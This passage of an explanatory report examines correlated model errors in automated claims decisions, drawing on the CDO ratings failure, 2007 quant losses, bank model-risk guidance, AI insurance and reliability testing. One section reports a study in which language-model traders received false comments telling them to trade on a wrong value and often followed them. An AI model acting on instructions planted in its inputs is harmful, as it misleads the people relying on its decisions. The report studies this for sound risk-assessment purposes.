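Griffin and Tang could not explain these additions by the experience of the CDO's managers, by insurance or by other protections. CDOs with larger additions were also downgraded more later. Only 1.4% of the AAA securities from before April 2007 met the agency's AAA standard for default risk, and more than 90% met only the AA standard, the next one down. After that date, most new AAA securities met the AAA standard exactly. If the agency had followed both its model and its default standard throughout, the securities it rated AAA would have averaged BBB.

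This is strong evidence that a better model would not have been enough. The study measured ratings, not motives, so it does not prove that the analysts were deliberately pleasing their customers. In 2005, a committee of central banks had judged the conflicts of interest to be no worse than for ordinary bonds, because agencies had reputations to protect.

Model error still seems necessary to explain the worst cases. The agencies' departures from their own model account for a fall from AAA to BBB on average, but BBB is still investment grade, and nearly all of Merrill Lynch's AAA slices ended up below investment grade. The models were probably too optimistic, and the agencies then added to the optimism. A claims office could repeat the agencies' mistake if managers are allowed to override a failed test, or if the contractor that supplies the system also chooses the tests. The office should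 record every departure from its own rules so that an outsider can check whether the departures all favour approval.

### August 2007

Correlation can also come from how people respond to losses. In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to trade shares lost large sums, although the stock market as a whole moved little. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo could not see the funds' trades, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type, which bought shares that had recently done badly and sold those that had done well. Without borrowing to enlarge its bets, the strategy lost about 7% in three days and regained most of this on the fourth.

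Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage securities. Its sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings. Some of those funds then had to sell too, which caused further losses. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, but the rapid recovery supports it. If bad news about the companies had caused the losses, prices would have been less likely to recover.

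This could happen even if every fund's model was sound. Each fund could have estimated its risks correctly from past prices and still missed the danger, which depended on how many others held the same shares and would sell them under pressure. Public agencies could face a similar problem with their emergency plans. If ten agencies use one claims model and all plan to hire the same temporary caseworkers when it fails, each plan looks adequate by itself, but the caseworkers cannot cover all ten agencies in the same week.

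### Language-model agents in a simulated market

Lo also co-wrote a September 2026 study of this problem in AI, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked each of seven language models about 64 trading situations, five times per situation. They removed the part of each response that moved the price towards the asset's true value, then measured how much the remaining parts agreed.

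More capable models agreed more, but having the same developer made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of models could reduce the variance of the remaining part only from 0.021 to 0.010, about as much as averaging two independent models would. The statistical test is weaker than it looks because it treats 21 pairs as independent observations when they all come from the same seven models. Several of those models were small, so the trend may not hold among the strongest models.

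Agreement helped when the information was good. In a simulated market with a single asset, Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with copies of one language model. The more copies they added, the more closely the price followed the true value, even after sudden changes. This held for all three models they tried.

They then gave every trader the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of random traders. One model's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time. When the eight comments were vague and conflicting instead, every order from all three models moved the price in the right direction.

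The false comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether the models would follow bad instructions. Each version ran only three times, in a market much simpler than a real one. The result is still relevant to an office, because a misleading circular could reach every copy of its model just as the comments reached every trader. If the office tested the model only with accurate guidance, agreement among the copies would look like a strength.

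### What US regulators ask of banks

After the crisis, US banking regulators issued guidance in April 2011 on managing the risk of wrong or misused models. It shaped banks' practices until 17 April 2026, when the regulators jointly replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew older guidance on credit scoring and on models that detect money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

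The new text keeps two central ideas from 2011. One is "effective challenge", which means criticism by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get the model changed. Frontline staff in Robodebt had the knowledge but lacked the influence to get the scheme changed.

The other is that a bank should assess the risk of its models together as well as separately, looking for shared assumptions, data or methods that could make several models wrong at once. This requires an inventory of the models it uses. The bank should also apply the same principles to models it buys, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. In a claims office, such an inventory would show whether the claims model, the second check and the auditors all depend on one set of payroll records.

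Banks should also normally test a model before its first use, compare its results with what later happens, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. If they need a model urgently, they can limit its use until the tests are complete. The amount of testing and monitoring should depend on how much harm the model could do.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models makes a bank unsafe or breaks the law.

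The guidance's definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that do not rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. Robodebt's averaging, which divided yearly income by the number of fortnights, would probably not have counted as a model. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. Banks are still expected to control them, and KPMG notes that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including these types. For now, a bank that replaced a traditional scoring model with a language model could move the decision outside the guidance.

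### Why insurers are wary of AI losses

Insurance depends on customers' losses being at least partly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss from its AI system. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will pay more than about $130 million in only one year in 1,000. If all the companies use one model that fails everywhere once in 100 years, the insurer's costs resemble those of system B, with no claims in most years and a $10 billion bill in the year the model fails.

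Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. The newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

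An insurer's request to exclude a risk is weak evidence of the risk's size, because insurers may also exclude risks that they lack the data to price or whose legal position is unclear. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* describes disputes over whether a model's developer, data supplier, installer or user should pay for a financial loss. It also lists dependence on a few models, vendors or infrastructure providers as a separate, systemic type of risk.

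*The AI Resilience Challenge*, which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026, distinguishes concentration risk, in which many firms depend on the same supplier, from correlation risk, in which separate systems respond or fail in similar ways. Buying from several suppliers may not reduce either risk, because their products can run on the same underlying model or cloud service, or learn from similar data. The researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026).

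Correlated model errors are harder to notice than a shared outage. Every customer knows within minutes when a shared cloud service stops, but if several models keep working while misreading the same rule, nobody may notice until complaints build up. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that failures could spread across whole industries, and *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026) reports that such risks are becoming harder to price. But the study did not measure how often these failures occur or what they cost. Its interviews were mostly with one insurer's executives, so they show what that insurer worries about but cannot be used to estimate ρ.

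Exclusions still affect the claims office directly, because an uninsured contractor is more likely to go bankrupt in a bad year. Before signing a contract, the office should check whether the contractor's policy covers AI errors, and whether the limit applies to each claim or to all claims caused by the same fault.

### Where the comparison fails

Banks eventually find out about their losses, because a borrower who stops paying leaves a record and the lender has a strong reason to read it when its own money is at stake. But the office loses nothing from a wrong refusal until somebody objects, and its records omit errors that nobody reports.

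Many financial risks also have a public price. One index, which followed 20 BBB-rated mortgage securities from early 2007, fell from above 98 cents on the dollar to about five by August 2008. The drop came too late to help many investors, but everyone could see from it that something was badly wrong. Nobody trades claims decisions, so an office has to rely on its own audits for warning.

Decades of records exist for ordinary loans. The Moody's data that Benmelech and Dlugosz used as a benchmark cover more than 11,000 companies and other borrowers, beginning in 1970. Even with such data, the rating agencies failed when they moved to a type of loan with little history. The claims office would also have little history after every major update. If it released a new version each month, each version would decide about 83,000 claims and, at an average error rate of 0.0105%, make about nine errors.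 Claimants would report roughly one of them, which is too little data to estimate a correlation.

The office does have some advantages over a bank. It can remove a fault once it finds the cause, whereas a bank can do little to remove a recession. The office can also run last year's claims through next month's model, while a bank cannot repeat last year's lending in a different economy. Finally, the office can plant test cases and give a new version only a few claims.

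Using the Basel correlations for claims software would give a false impression of precision, because those values describe how borrowers depend on the economy. It would be more useful to have an outside body set a cautious value, as the Basel rules do, so that an office or its contractor can't choose a convenient one. But if that shared value were too low, all the agencies would set their targets too loosely at once. The body would need to publish its evidence, revise the value after failures and allow stricter targets for agencies that share a model.

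## Setting the final target and testing whether a system meets it

Whoever chooses the correlation, the office needs a target that limits both the average rate of ordinary errors, which rise and fall with conditions, and the frequency of large shared faults.

### The target in one table

The table starts from the rate allowed if errors are independent, and each row adds one step to those above it. Where a step lists two assumptions, the favourable one comes first.

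| Step | Favourable: average rate | Favourable: large faults | Unfavourable: average rate | Unfavourable: large faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 0.187% | none | 0.187% | none |
| Correlation: ρ = 0.05 or 0.3 | 0.024% | none | 0.0021% | none |
| Half the allowance for bad years goes to large faults | 0.020% | 1 in 2,000 years | 0.0013% | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Detection stops 90% of large faults in time, or none | 0.020% | 1 in 200 years | 0.0013% | 1 in 2,000 years |
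| Second check misses 30% of ordinary errors, or all | 0.082% | 1 in 200 years | 0.0013% | 1 in 2,000 years |
| People exploit the system 100 times a year, or 1,000 | 0.077% | 1 in 200 years | 0.0006% | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Repair halves the error rate after three months, or has no effect | 0.12% at launch | 1 in 200 years | 0.0006% | 1 in 2,000 years |

Later checks and repairs each multiply the number of errors the first system can be allowed to make. If the second check misses 30% of errors, the first system can make 2,000 / 0.3, or about 6,670, before 2,000 reach claimants. If detection fails to stop one large fault in ten, such faults can occur ten times as often as they could without detection. If repairs halve the error rate after three months, the rate averages 62.5% of its starting value over the first year, so the launch rate can be 1.6 times the year's target average.

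Error counts can be added together, and so can the frequencies of different causes of a bad year. In the favourable case, the target allows 1,900 errors besides the 100 that are exploited.

Correlation does neither, so the office has to recalculate the average whenever another step changes the number of errors it can tolerate. If L is that number for the first system, the allowed average is

p = N[N⁻¹(L / 1,000,000) × √(1 − ρ) − 3.29√ρ].

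The 3.29 replaces the earlier 3.09 because ordinary errors are now allowed to cause a bad year only once in 2,000 years. In the favourable case, L is (2,000 − 100) / 0.3, or about 6,330. The second check multiplies L by 3.3 but the allowed average by 4.1.

Audits, staged releases and the second check tend to catch the same faults. If audits and staging each stop 90% of large faults, together they stop 99% only if their misses are independent. If both miss the same faults, such as those that begin with the next tax year, together they still stop only 90%. The table therefore includes no reduction in large faults from the second check. The office could also count a safeguard twice by measuring the error rate after the safeguard has taken effect. A rate measured on decisions already sent to claimants includes the effect of the second check, and one measured after a year of repairs includes the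 effect of those repairs.

The office's current rate of 0.1% meets the favourable target but is about 175 times too high for the unfavourable one. Correlation accounts for much of the gap. Raising ρ to 0.3 while keeping the other favourable assumptions lowers the launch rate from 0.12% to 0.008%. Removing the second check instead lowers it to 0.03%, and assuming 1,000 exploited errors rather than 100 lowers it to 0.06%. An office with little time for research should probably spend it estimating ρ.

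### How many error-free cases a test needs

If a system has an error rate of p, it gets n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if n independent cases produce no errors, the error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing a rate below 0.01% therefore takes 30,000 error-free cases.

| Rate to show | Error-free cases needed | Time at 40 audits a day |
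|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 2,500 | 3 months |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3 years |
| 0.0006% | 500,000 | 50 years |

A system that only just meets the target will nearly always fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.005%, half the target in the middle row, has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 0.00035%. The office could allow one error instead, but would then need to test about 47,000 cases.

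Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how much an error-free test result should shift the odds between two possible error rates. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, 30,000 error-free cases multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by 4.5, and about 46,000 multiply them by ten. Kaur compared eight sets of AI safety tests with this standard and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

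The rule also assumes that the testers recognise every error. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells them to ask how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. If the office's auditors recognise only half of all errors, they need 60,000 cases instead of 30,000.

Finally, the cases have to be independent. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives an example in which results from the same group have a correlation of only 0.01. With groups of 1,000, even that correlation makes the variance 11 times as large. If the office tested 30,000 claims in 30 such batches, it would get about as much information as from 2,700 independent claims.

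### How many fault-free years a test needs

Evidence about large faults accumulates with years of operation, regardless of how many claims the office decides each year. Showing that a shared fault occurs less than once in 100 years takes about 300 fault-free system-years, and showing that it occurs less than once in 1,000 years takes about 3,000. Showing that a system meets the targets in the table would take 600 and 6,000 fault-free system-years.

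If 300 offices run the same model for a year, a fault in the model affects all of them, so for that fault they provide little more evidence than one office. A new version of the model also makes evidence from earlier years less relevant.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, set out this problem for aircraft and other critical systems. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, they put its chance of running for a further time t at

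t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If an assessor has no other evidence, a program that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running for as long again. Rules for civil aircraft called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An assessor would have to test a program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to expect even odds of another billion hours without failure. For the claims office, ten years without a bad year would give a 91% chance of avoiding one next year, and a 99.9% chance would take 999 years. This is fewer than the 3,000 years needed for 95% confidence because the 99.9% is only a best estimate.

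Correcting faults during testing improves reliability less and less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini found this in one command-and-control system, where the faults that remained rarely caused failures. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures rose only 3.7-fold.

They also considered evidence from outside the test, such as a supplier's record. If a supplier has succeeded eight times out of eight and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that its next system succeeds is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%. This is useful, though far below the confidence an aircraft needs. Combining several kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but they thought even these fell well short. They recommended designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on extreme software reliability. Under British nuclear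 industry guidelines, for example, designers could not assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

### Combining tests with other evidence

Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stand by their basic message but reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software. Cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubt is then whether the test itself is sound, including whether the program that marks the answers is right. They also give more weight to evidence that a simple system contains no faults, since a fault-free system would never fail however long it ran.

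In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examine how much confidence an assessor can have in a system when they suspect that its test results are correlated. The assessor states beliefs about the failure rate and the chance of correlation, and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the test results. In the main example, the assessor believes there is a 5% chance that failures tend to follow failures and successes to follow successes. As error-free tests accumulate, this lowest confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

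The fall makes sense because a very long error-free run could mean that the system is excellent, but it could also mean that the tests are too easy or the marking misses failures. More tests of the same kind would not show which is true. The fall goes all the way to zero because of the worst-case assumption that one success guarantees all the others. Few assessors would believe that literally, but they would be right to stop adding tests at some point and check the tests instead.

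Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find two ways to avoid this fall in confidence. The first is to have good evidence, before testing, that the system may have no faults. If the assessor is 70% confident of this and sees a 5% chance of positive correlation, their formula makes confidence level off at about 93%. An assessor might have such evidence for a small set of fixed rules in a claims office, but is unlikely to have it for a language model. The second is to observe a few failures, which can eventually give more confidence than a perfect record because they rule out the possibility that the test never shows a failure. The office gets some of the same reassurance from the wrong decisions it plants among its auditors' files, which show whether the auditors notice errors.

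### Estimating how much errors cluster

To estimate correlation, the office groups its audited claims and checks whether the number of errors varies more between groups than chance would explain. Grouping by day can reveal a brief failure, and grouping by model version can reveal a bad update. Grouping by type of input can reveal that the system misreads a kind of payslip, and grouping by data source can reveal a faulty set of records. A steady difference between data sources matters mainly if claims from the worse source suddenly increase.

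Dividing the actual variance between groups by the variance expected under independence gives an estimate of the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)φ, where n is now the number of claims in each group. *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (John, Bang and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship for medical trials that compare two treatments repeatedly in one patient. Each patient is a group in these trials, as each year is for the claims office.

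Suppose the office audits 10,000 claims a year for ten years and finds 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 16 and 33 errors, listed from the best year to the worst. The average is 10, or 0.1%. If errors were independent, the variance would be 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 10. The actual variance is about 82. The ratio is 8.2, so

1 + 9,999φ = 8.2,

and φ is about 0.0007. In the one-factor model with an average error rate of 0.1%, this corresponds to ρ = 0.05, the favourable value in the target table. Ten years are enough to reject independence here, because the ratio would exceed 3.1 only about once in 1,000 times by chance. They give only a rough value for φ.

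Some statistical software reports a correlation that, like ρ, is measured on a hidden scale. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* warns researchers not to use that correlation in a formula that needs φ.

Ignoring correlation also makes an estimated error rate look far too precise. In simulations of repeated AI judgments, Zhang and Martinez found that when the correlation was 0.5 or more, a 95% interval that assumed independence contained the true error rate at most 2% of the time. Their corrected method did much better at moderate correlations but also became unreliable at high ones.

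### Why a record without a bad year is not enough

The year with 33 errors contributes most of the variance in the worked example. If the office had started its audits a year later and missed that year, the other nine years would give φ = 0.00015 and ρ ≈ 0.015. The office would then have relaxed the allowed average, before any of the other steps, from 0.024% to 0.061%.

For a sudden fault, even a perfect record provides almost no evidence about the tail. System B has a 90% chance of ten clean years, and a system with the same fault once in 1,000 years has a 99% chance. Ten clean years therefore shift the odds between them by less than 10%, although only the second system meets the original limit. Better statistics cannot fix this, because ten years of data are too few to distinguish the two systems.

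### What the agent reliability study measured

Published tests of AI agents have begun to measure more than average accuracy. The most detailed is the February 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues, which originally covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's research centre CITP. A later version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

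The models did 165 general tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Besides running each task five times, the study reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made the models' software tools fail 20% of the time. It reports 12 measures in four groups:

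- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result, take similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness is how much accuracy remains after the changes to wording, format and tools.
- Predictability is whether a model's stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety is how often a model breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the breaches are.

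Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and almost not at all on the general ones. Most models still performed well when a tool failed or a format changed, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds.

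The study leaves safety out of its overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe, and the office needs a limit on bad years for the same reason. However, the study does not measure whether many different cases go wrong together. It also used only two sets of tasks, one software setup for each, and a language model to judge safety. A good score would be a reason to consider a model for the office, but it would not show the value of ρ or how often a large fault occurs.

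### Creating the bad year on purpose

The office cannot wait for a bad year to test its system, but it can create the conditions for one in a copy. Testers can reverse dates, remove a payroll feed, load last year's benefit rates or give both systems a manual that contradicts itself. They should then run the whole process, including the audits, the alarm and the people with the authority to stop it. They should check whether the office stops each fault before it would have caused 2,000 wrong decisions.

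Deliberately introducing faults gives much more evidence per test than waiting for them to arise. If the office's defences stop all 600 varied faults in a test, we can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 200. If such a fault arises once in ten years, one then gets through less than once in 2,000 years. Showing the same thing from operating records would take 6,000 years without an unstopped fault. Kaur makes a similar point about tests designed to provoke failure. If a test makes an unsafe system fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10%, a single pass gives about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary error-free cases at an error rate of 0.1%.

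The calculation depends on the 600 faults resembling those that will occur in actual work. Six hundred versions of the reversed date would count as little more than one test. The office also has to estimate how often faults arise, so it should record every fault it catches, including those that did no harm.

The office can also replay past shocks. It can run claims from the last recession, or from the weeks after a change in the law, through the current system and compare the system's answers with the final outcomes after appeals. Unlike invented faults, these claims include problems that really occurred together, such as more claims, unusual work histories and late records. But there are few past shocks, and a model trained on those claims will do better on them than on a new shock. The old decisions may also contain the mistake the office is looking for.

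The method from Jones and colleagues can extend such tests to about 1,000 times as many inputs. Its margin of error is wide, so it is better suited to choosing which claims to investigate than to certifying a limit of 2,000.

Setting a hard cap on volume requires only one of these estimates, the time it takes to find a fault. Suppose the office is confident that an outside check, such as comparison with employers' records, will reveal any fault within 20 working days. If the system can issue no more than 100 refusals a day without human approval, a fault that makes all of them wrong causes at most 2,000 wrong refusals. Simple software outside the model should count these refusals and stop them at 100 a day.

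If the office normally refuses 400 claims a day, staff would have to decide the 300 above the cap, which takes about 20 full-time people at half an hour per claim. The office could raise the cap if it found faults faster. Finding them within ten days would allow 200 automatic refusals a day, and finding them within five days would allow 400, so the cap would no longer delay anyone in an ordinary week.
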